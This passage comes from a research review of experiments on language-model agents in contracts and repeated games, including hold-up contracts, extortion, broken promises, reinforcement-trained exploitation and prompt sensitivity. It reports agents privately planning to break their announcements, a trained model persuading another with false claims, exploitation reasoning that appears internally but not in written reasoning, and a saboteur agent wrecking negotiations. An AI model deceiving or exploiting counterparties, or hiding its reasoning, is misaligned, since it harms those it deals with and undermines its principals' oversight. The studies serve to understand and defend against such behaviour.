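- With a plain option, which ruled out any other price, the seller adapted the unit in all 288 games.
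- With no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option, the seller adapted it in none of the 864 games.
- With a fixed price, the buyer refused to sign in all 288 games.

The reference price was a sentence telling both sides that $15,000 was a commonly quoted but non-binding price. It tested whether merely naming a figure would affect the agents, as contract terms affect people. The sentence did not affect whether the agents invested.

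Under the renegotiable option, people had adapted the unit about two-thirds of the time. The agents never did, because the sellers correctly predicted what the buyers would do. When asked how much more revenue they expected from adapting, sellers answered $15,000 on average under the plain option and less than $300 wherever the buyer could set the price.

No seller adapted the unit in those games, so the researchers questioned buyer agents separately to find out what they would pay for an adapted one. They told some of the buyers that the seller had already done the work. Every buyer offered $1,000 or less for a unit worth $22,000. When the researchers tripled all the values, making the unit worth $66,000, the buyers still offered no more than $1,000. No buyer chose to pay the option price.

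The instruction to maximise profit might have caused this behaviour, so Yao and colleagues ran another 576 games without it. The sellers again adapted every time under a plain option, and never under a renegotiable option or without a contract. But the rules still described the outcomes in money, and one of the two wordings called them profit, so the agents could easily guess what to aim for. The result doesn't show how an agent would behave if its principal had asked it to treat suppliers fairly.

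The models might also have remembered from textbooks that an option protects an investment. To check this, the researchers changed the numbers so that adapting no longer made sense. In one game, adapting cost $8,000, the option price was $10,000, and even an unadapted unit was worth $14,000 to the buyer. The buyer would exercise the option whether or not the seller adapted the unit, so adapting would waste $8,000. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted.

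In another set of games, adapting would win the sale but cost more than the option price. Only nine of these games reached the seller's decision. Claude Opus 5.5 was the seller in all nine and never adapted. GPT-6.1 Sol had refused to sign these contracts. Together, the results suggest that the models based their decisions on the numbers they were given, although nine games are weak evidence for the second case.

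Smaller models did worse at this kind of bargaining. In a separate test, the buyer made the investment and then made an offer to a simple selling program, which would accept as little as $500. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol invested the right amount and offered $500 every time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, lost an average of $88,900 out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far too much. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost $31,800. When the researchers told them the lowest price the program would accept, the losses fell to $37,200 for Luna and $5,100 for Haiku. A firm that uses a cheaper model could lose much more through bad offers than it saves in running costs.

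The design leaves out most of what might protect a seller in practice. The two sides never trade again, so the buyer has no future business to lose, and the seller can't build a reputation for refusing low offers. Both know what the unit is worth and what adapting it costs, whereas the buyer in month four can't see the supplier's costs. The sellers also can't explain, protest or threaten. Because they never invested under a renegotiable option, we can't tell from the study how an agent that had already spent the $8,000 would answer an offer of $1,000. It might accept, as theory predicts, or refuse, as some of the pen wholesalers in Chennai did.

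For now, Yao and colleagues advise using an option that excludes renegotiation, provided the parties can commit to it. The law makes that commitment difficult.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Wyse and colleagues tested agents that could make commitments enforced by a program. In their game, CT-Bench, two players start in one corner of a small board of red and blue squares and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't get there. On some boards each player needs the other's chips, on others only one does, and on the rest neither does.

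In the main version, players can't hand over chips in advance. They can only promise to pay for a partner's later move, and they can break that promise. Without a contract, they failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small version of Qwen, a Chinese model.

The researchers then added contracts, which the players had eight turns to negotiate before anyone moved. They tested three types in separate games:

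- A coded trading contract lists particular squares and who will pay for them. A program takes the chip automatically when the other player moves there. If the player that owes the chip has none left, it scores zero for the whole game.
- A plain-language trading contract covers the same kind of promise but consists only of the players' conversation. On each turn, another language model reads the conversation and decides whether the contract covers the proposed move.
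- A coded points contract shares the rewards. For example, a player might promise 10 points to its partner if it reaches the goal, and a program transfers them at the end.

| Type of contract | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Coded trading contract | 89% | 79% |
| Plain-language trading contract | 75% | 57% |
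| Coded points contract | 78% | 62% |

Only the coded trading contract clearly raised cooperation. On boards where both players needed help, the plain-language contract reduced the share of games in which both reached the goal from 61% without a contract to 46%, while the coded one raised it to 79%.

The model that interpreted the conversations made too few errors to explain the problem. The researchers found only three among 1,155 moves it had approved, and each time it had mistaken a square for a nearby one. The agreements were also similar in scope. In both versions, each player used the contract for about 1.3 squares on average but needed two chips from the other, so the players still had to make some trades during play.

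Under the plain-language contract, the language models proposed too few further trades, at 1.4 per game compared with 3.0 under the coded contract. When they decided against trading, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the coded version. Wyse and colleagues think the plain-language contract anchored the models' decisions so strongly that the models overlooked the need for more trade.

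A buyer's agent could make a similar mistake if its contract sets the price and quantity but leaves out freight. It may assume everything is settled until a freight charge appears on an invoice. Before signing, the agent could list the points the contract doesn't cover and ask the supplier about each one.

The coded contract was easier to enforce than most real contracts, because a program can track every move in a board game but can't check whether a delivery contains 940 units or 1,000. A court would probably also refuse to enforce a penalty as extreme as the coded contract's, which could wipe out a player's whole score over a single missing chip.

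Contracts also changed how the players divided the gains. On boards where only one player needed help, the coded trading contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68%. The score of the stronger player, which could reach the goal alone, did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the models tended to settle for balanced terms because they failed to spot how the stronger player could use its position.

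The stronger player did better when it knew how much its partner depended on it. In a test with GPT-4.1 and the points contract, the stronger player negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips and routes, and 5.1 when they couldn't. So a buyer's agent explaining why a delivery is urgent should avoid adding that the factory will have to close without the delivery, because the supplier could use that information to set its next price.

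Some boards also gave one player control of the last squares before the goal. Once that player had secured its own route, it no longer needed its partner and could break its promise, much as a customer in ContractSim could withhold the last payment. Without a contract, players in this position broke 30% of their promises on those squares. The points contract reduced this to 21% by giving them a share of the reward if their partner reached the goal. A supply contract could similarly include a bonus for the supplier after the twelfth delivery, though the buyer might then be tempted to withhold it.

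Wyse and colleagues used older models than the other two studies, so the large difference between coded and plain-language contracts may shrink with stronger models, which might notice sooner that they still need to trade. Each model played against a copy of itself, and all except GPT-4.1 played each combination of board and contract only once.

### Changing the terms midway

None of these three experiments lets one party propose new terms during the contract and the other question them or bargain over them. A caterer in ContractSim whose ingredient prices have risen can't ask for more money or show its receipts. It can only absorb the cost or deliver less, and if it delivers less, the customer sees only that dishes are missing. In CT-Bench, the players can arrange extra trades as they move, but they can't amend the contract. In the hold-up game, the buyer can name a new price, but the seller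 can only accept or reject it. Sajja and colleagues leave renegotiation to future work, as do Wyse and colleagues.

With modest modifications, ContractSim could test how agents respond when the other party changes the terms. Halfway through the contract, the caterer could ask for a higher price, sometimes after a real rise in its costs and sometimes without one. The simulator already records ingredient costs, so researchers would know which requests were justified. They could measure whether the customer's agent pays the higher price more often when costs have really risen, and whether it asks for receipts before deciding. Some of the receipts should be false, because an agent that accepts any document would be easy to cheat.

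Such a test should also let the customer pay under protest or refer the request to its principal. Without those options, a model may have to either agree to the request or stop trading. In month four of the supply deal, stopping would leave the buyer with $2,000 a month from its other source, when a short message might have restored the $10 price.

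## Experiments on retaliation and exploitation among language models

The exploiting partners in ContractSim took the money or the food and gave nothing back, so the models could easily recognise them. Other researchers have used repeated games to test models against subtler partners, including some that cooperate just often enough to keep the other side playing, and one that betrays a cooperative agent and then makes amends. Most of these games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual scores (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). In 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then a leading model, never went back to cooperating after its partner defected once, but later models have behaved in more varied ways.

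### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models against four programmed partners, two of them extortionate and two generous. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each partner.

The harsher extortioner defects in the first round and whenever the model defected in the round before. After a round in which the model cooperated, the extortioner cooperates 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that round, and 54% of the time if it defected. A model that always cooperates averages about 1.9 points a round while the extortioner averages 3.7, the same split as in the earlier example of extortion. The generous partners always cooperate after the model cooperates, and sometimes after it defects.

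Three of the models are reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, and the other two are instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly. The table shows two measures in percentage points. The first is how much more often the model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The second is how much less often it cooperated after a partner exploited it than after both had cooperated.

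| Model | Type | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Fall after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

Llama 3.1 cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it. A buyer's agent with this tendency would be easiest to overcharge just after someone had overcharged it.

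Qwen3 reacted most strongly. Its cooperation rate fell by 93 percentage points, so it cooperated at least 93% of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7% of the time after being exploited. But against extortioners, the reasoning models mostly ended up in mutual defection, earning close to 1 point a round. Against the harsher extortioner, that was about 0.9 points less than they could have earned by giving in. The extortioner was a fixed program that couldn't learn from punishment, so losing these points gained the models nothing. A real supplier might lower its price again if it were losing orders.

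Qwen3's written reasoning shows why it sometimes defected against generous partners too. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average in that round and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, so defecting is better for any p. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it treats p as fixed, even though defecting now makes the partner less likely to cooperate later.

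Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the models that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. The reminder widened the gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones from 53 to 80 points, but it made little difference to Llama 3.1. They tested only these two models, but a firm could easily try a similar reminder on its own agent.

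Jung and colleagues limited the instruction-tuned models to 100 words of reasoning, while the reasoning models could first write up to 60 lines, so comparing the two types doesn't isolate the effect of model type. All five models are also far smaller than the ones a large firm would probably use to negotiate.

In a separate test of one-round games, the models saw a stranger's recent moves and a public score based on them. Reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models' rate was 37 points higher. Telling the models that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and by 4 among instruction-tuned models. So a buyer might get slightly more cooperation from a supplier's agent by telling it that other buyers will see its delivery record.

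### One betrayal and one concession

An agent that retaliates also needs to know when to stop. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, where two firms repeatedly choose how much to produce. Each unit earns 15 minus the two firms' total output. If each firm maximizes only its own profit, both produce 5 units and each earns 25. If both cut output to 3.75 units, each earns about 28.1.

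The two agents began by producing 5 units each. One cut its output to 4 in round 2, the other responded by cutting its output too, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75. In round 6, the researchers took over the second firm and made it produce 5.625 units, the most profitable output when the other firm produces 3.75. The Gemini agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, the researchers cut the second firm's output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75.

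This concession was expensive for the firm that made it. A firm that produces 2.5 units while its partner produces 3.75 earns about 21.9, while the partner earns 32.8, which is more than the partner gets from ordinary cooperation. The concession therefore resembles Farrell and Maskin's remedy, in which the offender pays the victim, as the supplier would by charging $9 for two months. The test doesn't show whether simply returning to 3.75 units would have been enough.

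The evidence is a single example from one model. The retaliation was also mild, since the agent only went back to producing 5 units, as it had before the two firms began to cooperate. The agent may also have retaliated partly because its prompt told it to. Yao, Chen and Zhang print a sample prompt for cooperative play, written for a different game, that instructs the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it, and the Gemini agent may have had similar instructions.

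The agent also cooperated less near the end, as theory predicts. It raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round it chose the output that earned it the most.

### Misjudging the other player

A concession works only if the other side recognises it. In Chaipat Tirapongprasert's study, guided by Das and Dube, a small model often mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, and Tirapongprasert also measured how this mistake develops. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 50 games against each of five programmed opponents: tit-for-tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random, and one that cooperates until the model first defects, then always defects.

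Tirapongprasert split the model's reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, the model answered two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent it faced and one about its next move. Tirapongprasert could then compare the model's answers before it began to reason with its answers at the end.

Reasoning before answering, rather than answering immediately, usually made the model more likely to choose the most profitable action. Against the opponent that always cooperates, where that action is to exploit it, the average probability of choosing it rose from 27% to 83%. Against the one that always defects, it rose from 34% to 94%. Against tit-for-tat, where the best action is to cooperate, it fell from 71% to 35%.

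The model could have tested its suspicion at little risk. Its prompt gave each game a 70% chance of continuing after every round. Suppose both sides keep defecting, and the model cooperates once. If the opponent always defects, the model loses 1 point. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it will cooperate in the next round, and the model can then restore cooperation, for an average net gain of about 3.7 points, including the point lost in the test. The test is worth making if there is more than about a 21% chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat.

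In the last ten rounds, the model still gave tit-for-tat an average probability of 43%, yet its average probability of defecting was 73%. The 43% combines games in which the model had identified tit-for-tat with games in which it had almost ruled it out. Still, a buyer's agent in a feud with a supplier could place one small order at the old price every month or two, whatever it believes about the supplier.

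A principal that reads its agent's reasoning may not find out why the agent stopped cooperating. Tirapongprasert also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is close to producing. In one round against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared internally 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the written reasoning mentioned exploitation. In 74% of rounds across all the games, words about exploitation appeared internally but never in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about punishment in 71% of rounds.

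### Promises that agents plan to break

A supplier might answer a complaint by promising to return to the $10 price next month. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested how well agents keep such promises, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games of ten rounds each, with 20 runs for every combination of models and game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, told the others what it would do, and then chose its action. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

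When all five agents used the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

- GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where diners split a restaurant bill, and 15.3% in one where the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort.
- Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the effort game, but 61.9% in a game where everyone loses unless somebody volunteers to pay a cost.
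- Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% in a game about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, and 10.2% in one about fishing from a shared lake.

An agent's honesty in one kind of deal is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another.

In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had usually planned to do so. In the restaurant game, for example, over 90% of the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama matched a private plan to say one thing and do another. In the volunteer game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements and mostly changed its plan after hearing the others.

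These figures may overstate how readily the models lie. The prompts told each agent to maximise its outcome and asked separately what it planned to do and what it would say, which suggests to the agent that the two can differ. The private plan is also just text that the model wrote, so it might not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Agents can break their announcements without hurting anyone. In the restaurant game, each diner gets 3 points if all five order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each gains by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99 points. The GPT-5.2 agents all ended up ordering the expensive meal and got 2 points each.

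In mixed groups, some agents clearly did worse than others. The table shows average points per round in the restaurant game when one agent used a different model from the rest and announced first.

| Group | Single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama agent among four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents | 2.00 | 2.00 |

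Llama tended to believe the others. When they announced the cheap meal, it ordered the cheap meal, while they ordered the expensive one and it paid part of their bills. The gap in points lasted from the first round through the tenth, although the Llama agent saw every broken promise. It did even worse when it announced last, earning 0.23 points among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents, perhaps because it had heard more false announcements by then. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, where believing an announcement doesn't directly give money to whoever made it.

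A supplier profits from promising to restore the price if the buyer keeps paying $11.50 in the meantime. The buyer's agent should therefore give such promises little weight until the supplier has kept one, and could ask for a credit on the current invoice instead.

Trust scores can also rise when agents become more honest but no more cooperative, as happened in the groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents. In the first round, almost all of them announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meal honestly. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4, but they kept ordering the expensive meal and earning 2 points. Similarly, a supplier that announces every price rise in advance and carries it out exactly would earn a high score for reliability without being any cheaper.

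### Training an agent to exploit or to reciprocate

The models in the experiments above had no special training for these games. A firm could also train its agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to higher rewards. When several agents learn at once, the ordinary method trains each to raise its own reward as if the others were not also learning.

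In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in this way on three ten-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma. All of the models ended up playing greedily, although nobody had told them to exploit anyone and they had at first cooperated some of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

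The most realistic of the games, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players each send one message and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time by telling the truth about their hands and letting the winner take all ten coins, which earns each player an average of 50 points a round. If both always ask for all ten, each averages 27.5.

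Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they didn't allow to learn. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the large model, which the researchers had set to low reasoning effort, accepted this. They got a similar result against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, but ran that experiment only once.

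This kind of training is cheap. Each run took about 56 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, and the run against GPT-5 nano cost about $300 more in OpenAI fees. A supplier that knew which model a buyer used could practise against it privately before making any demands.

To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called advantage alignment. It works in five steps:

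1. The model plays many games, about half of them against its current self and half against stored earlier versions.
2. For each turn, the method calculates each player's advantage, which is how much more that player earned from then on than in other games with the same random starting conditions.
3. It adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier turns, counting recent ones more heavily.
4. It multiplies this sum by the partner's advantage on the current turn, and adds the result to the agent's own advantage to get the turn's credit.
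5. It adjusts the model so that moves with positive credit become more likely and moves with negative credit less likely.

If A is the agent's advantage on this turn, B is the partner's, and S is the sum from the third step, then

credit = A + β × γ × B × S.

Here β sets how much the partner's result matters, and γ is a discount factor. If β is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. For the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so β × γ is 0.45. With made-up advantages, the formula works like this:

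| How the agent has done recently | Its move | A | B | Credit in ordinary training | Credit with advantage alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well (S = 2) | Helps the partner | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Badly (S = −2) | Helps the partner | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Well (S = 2) | Hurts the partner | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Badly (S = −2) | Hurts the partner | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Ordinary training always discourages helping a partner and rewards hurting it. Advantage alignment rewards helping the partner when things are going well and hurting it when they are not, which leads to play much like tit-for-tat. In one sample game of Trust-and-Split, a trained agent responded to a greedy proposal by becoming greedy itself, then cooperated again once its partner did.

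The researchers compared these agents with greedy agents produced by ordinary training and with unconditional cooperators, which they trained to maximise the two players' combined total. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
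| Advantage alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment and unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent could earn 50.6 points a round against an unconditional cooperator but only 30.0 against an agent trained with advantage alignment. Two agents with that training earned 41.6 each, so cooperating with such an agent earned more than trying to exploit it. The researchers also trained new agents specifically to beat the finished ones, and these learned to cooperate instead. But the finished agents took somewhat more than their fair share from partners that never retaliated.

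The method is still unreliable. In both bargaining games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs failed and produced malformed text. Training also requires data on what both players earned, which a firm can get in a simulation but not from a real supplier. Once trained, the agent needs only its own information.

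Piche and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of telling an ordinary model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where copying the last move is easy. The instruction didn't produce the same reliable cooperation in the two bargaining games, where the agent has to judge whether a proposal or a message counts as a defection.

### Changing the prompt but not the game

All these results depend on prompts, and small changes to a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prompt changes in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They ran each version of the prompt 30 times with the same rules and scores. The models played either a copy of themselves or one of four programmed opponents.

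The largest effect came from the layout of the persona, the part of the prompt that describes the agent. Every version described a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff, but one was written as a paragraph, one as a bulleted list and one as a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph.

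Against a partner that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose persona. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points per round and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest possible gap. The model must therefore have cooperated in practically every round with the prose persona and defected in practically every round with the table.

Other models' sensitivity to layout varied widely. The largest gap in cooperation was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek might have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

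The wording of the rules had a smaller but consistent effect. GPT-5.2 cooperated more when the prompt called the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" than when it used their standard names or described them in terms of risk. How the prompt displayed earlier rounds had little effect, usually changing cooperation by less than 10 points.

The 76-point gap is larger than the gap between generous and extortionate partners for any model in SODE under its standard prompt, which weakens any general claim about how a model responds to exploitation. Jung and colleagues used one standard wording of their game, so other wordings might have changed the ranking of their models. Piche and colleagues found that their models were sensitive to the required format for stating moves, and chose one that worked well enough.

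Differences within a single study are more trustworthy if the prompt stayed the same. The greedy and reciprocating agents of Piche and colleagues, for instance, differed in their training but played the same games. But a firm can't assume that its own agent will behave like the one in a study, even if both use the same model. It would have to test the agent with the exact instructions it plans to use, and test it again whenever someone edits them, because even a harmless-looking change, such as turning a paragraph about the firm's goals into a list, could make a cooperative agent start cheating suppliers.

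### From two moves to a real deal

A two-action game can show whether an agent notices repeated exploitation and whether it can get out of a feud. It is weaker evidence of whether the agent would stand up to the supplier in month four. In the prisoner's dilemma, retaliating by defecting always earns more in the current round, but the buyer loses $500 a month if it refuses to pay $11.50 and buys elsewhere. A model that retaliates in the game may only be following its immediate interest, and for the same reason it might pay the supplier.

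The Gemini agent in the Cournot game also earned slightly more by retaliating than it would have by staying at 3.75 units. In Trust-and-Split, asking for every coin is always the more profitable move in that round. None of these experiments shows a model giving up money to punish someone, the way some pen wholesalers in Chennai did when they refused a discount.

The games also leave out most reasons for an innocent breach. Players' costs cannot rise and their goods cannot go missing in transit, so a partner that defects has no hardship to explain and the other player has nothing to ask about.

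In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small open models play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini, with a short conversation in Portuguese before every choice. They gave the small models 20 different personalities and ran 160 games of 15 rounds each. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%.

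Agents tended to cooperate when they talked about friendship and to defect when they talked about money or revenge. But the researchers had given some agents vengeful or selfish personalities, which could have affected both their words and their moves. The experiment therefore can't show whether an apology changes the other side's next move. To find out, researchers would have to add or remove apologies while keeping the apologising player's moves the same.

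A partial concession is even harder to classify as cooperation or defection. Suppose the supplier responds to a protest by lowering its price from $11.50 to $10.75, halfway back to the agreed $10. An agent that counts this as another defection might leave and earn $2,000 a month elsewhere, instead of the $3,250 it could earn by accepting. If it counts the offer as cooperation and stops objecting, it gives up $750 a month it is owed under the contract. The better reply is probably to keep buying at $10.75 under protest while pressing for the rest, which is neither cooperation nor defection.

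## Tests of whether agents track the deal, the other party and their mandate

To object to a price of $10.75, the buyer's agent has to remember that the agreed price was $10. It also has to judge what the supplier is likely to do next and know whether its principal lets it pay the extra 75 cents. Three studies from 2026 each test one of these abilities.

### Losing track of an agreement

Linguists use the word "grounding" for what two speakers do to make sure they understand each other well enough. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tests grounding with a game in which two agents buy materials from a shared pool. The pool holds, for example, 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has $18 and three private projects, which need different mixes of materials and earn different numbers of points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and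 then place their orders separately. If their combined orders for any material exceed the pool's supply, both get nothing. They play four rounds and see each other's orders after each one.

The researchers paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every combination across 720 games. They used only puzzles that each model could solve alone when it knew both sides' projects, so any failure had to come from the interaction. The agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds, and in 24.7% when their goals conflicted most.

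Two other language models then read the games and labelled each round. A round could have several labels.

| Label | Meaning | All rounds | Rounds with excess orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | The agents held incompatible beliefs about the rules or each other's needs and didn't resolve them | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Agreement abandonment | An agent announced a plan, then acted against it without warning | 17.1% | 41.7% |
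| Coordination withdrawal | An agent retreated to a safe but poor option | 32.6% | 32.8% |
| Domain specialization | The agents divided up the materials or projects and kept to the division | 25.8% | 1.6% |
| Misalignment recovery | The agents noticed a misunderstanding and cleared it up | 23.8% | 0.9% |

The label covers more than firm agreements, so the 17.1% is not a rate of broken contracts. An agent can be counted for saying it is "leaning toward focusing on stone" and then buying something else.

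Yao, Zou and Hawkins read the games in which agents agreed on quantities and then ordered too much, and found two recurring patterns. They call the first "proposer amnesia". In one game, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner, GPT-5 mini, which accepted. When the proposer placed its order, it worked out its best purchase from scratch and ordered all 10 units of wood. Its reasoning mentioned roughly how much stone its partner would take, but not the wood it had promised to leave. Together they ordered 12 units of wood, and both got nothing.

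In the second pattern, an agent drops its own plan once it notices a more profitable one. Qwen proposed to take 6 units of stone, and Claude confirmed that it would take the other 4. After Claude had placed its order, Qwen worked out that 10 units would earn it 27 points. It ordered all 10 and told Claude to focus on wood and "the remaining stone", although there was none.

The partner would have had trouble telling these cases apart by looking only at the orders. The forgetful agent would have doubled its reward from 9 points to 18 if its order had gone through. The researchers leave it to future work to separate lapses like this from deliberate defection, so nobody knows how many of the abandoned plans were honest mistakes.

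Giving the agents more information prevented most misunderstandings but few broken commitments. In 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen, the researchers showed both agents the full list of projects before they started talking. Rounds with incompatible beliefs fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but agreement abandonment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. When the agents' last plan had worked but could have been better, they also repeated it more often, 46.7% of the time compared with 23.1% before.

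Changes to the prompt had mixed effects. Telling Claude and Qwen to begin each round by sharing their project details cut excess orders from 28.7% to 17.5% of rounds in the games with the most conflict, but telling them to think about the other side's goals made the best joint result rarer. Agents learned fairly well from failure. They almost never repeated an order that had just failed, and 83.3% of the rounds after a failure earned points. In trade, though, a failed round might mean a month without deliveries.

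The supplier's agent may have invoiced $11.50 in month four because it calculated a good price and forgot the agreed one. The buyer's agent could also be wrong, since agents running simulated businesses have misstated agreed terms to their suppliers. It should check its own record first, then quote the agreed price and the date it was agreed, and ask whether the supplier meant to change it. Meanwhile, it can pay the $10,000 it owes. An honest supplier will correct the invoice, and one that was testing the buyer will learn that the buyer checks invoices.

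A run of errors in the supplier's favour is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it seems. An agent that forgets a deal may fall back on whatever suits it best, as the one that ordered all the wood did, so even its honest errors will tend to favour its own side.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins suggest giving agents some kind of support for keeping commitments, but they didn't test any. A firm could have a program compare every order, invoice and payment with the recorded terms just before the agent sends it. A longer memory probably wouldn't be enough, since the agents in this game broke agreements they had made a few messages earlier.

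### Knowing whom to distrust

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that negotiate repeatedly could identify a party that wants the deal to fail. In their framework, TASMAN, the same five agents negotiate 20 projects one after another. Each agent represents an organisation, such as a company, a couriers' guild or an aviation safety body. A project has five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. The agents take turns proposing a package, which passes if four of the five accept it. If none passes within 15 rounds, there is no deal.

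One agent, the saboteur, secretly tries to make every negotiation fail but gives plausible reasons for its votes. In the main set of projects, between 8 and 10 packages would suit all four honest parties, who could pass any of them without the saboteur's vote. But if one honest party votes against such a package, the saboteur can block it by also voting against it.

Each agent keeps only one thing from one project to the next, a score between 0 and 1 for how much it trusts each of the other agents. The researchers compared three ways of setting the scores. In the first, the agent counts good and bad conduct, and the beta reputation system turns the counts into a score. In the second, the agent follows a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party cast a deciding vote against a proposal. In the third, the agent chooses its own criteria.

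An agent counted as detecting the saboteur if it trusted the saboteur less than every honest party. By the fifth project, the agents did so in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. The best method depended on the model. Across all the main projects, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its own criteria (98%) and worst with the rubric (74% to 77%). Grok 4.1 Fast did best with the rubric (about 96%) and worst with its own criteria (75% to 89%). The beta reputation system reached roughly 90% to 95% with both models, so it is a sensible choice for a firm that hasn't tested its model.

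Tough but honest parties can look like saboteurs. When Gemini used the rubric and voted on proposals from parties it distrusted, most of those proposals came from honest hard bargainers. A buyer's agent could likewise misjudge a supplier that refuses to sell below cost.

Having accurate scores didn't by itself produce significantly more deals. Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the "trust-agreement gap":

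gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with the same trust scores − its actual agreement rate.

The highest rate is the rate agents would reach with the best possible instructions for using the scores. Nobody can try every instruction, but if an instruction does better than none, the gap is at least as large as that improvement. The researchers therefore gave agents the scores that had been formed without advice, along with advice on how to use them. The table shows the results for Grok in a second set of projects, which had only one hard bargainer. Without trust scores, the agents reached a deal in 45.5% of these negotiations.

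| How agents set the scores | Deals without advice | Deals with the same scores and advice | Share of failures avoided |
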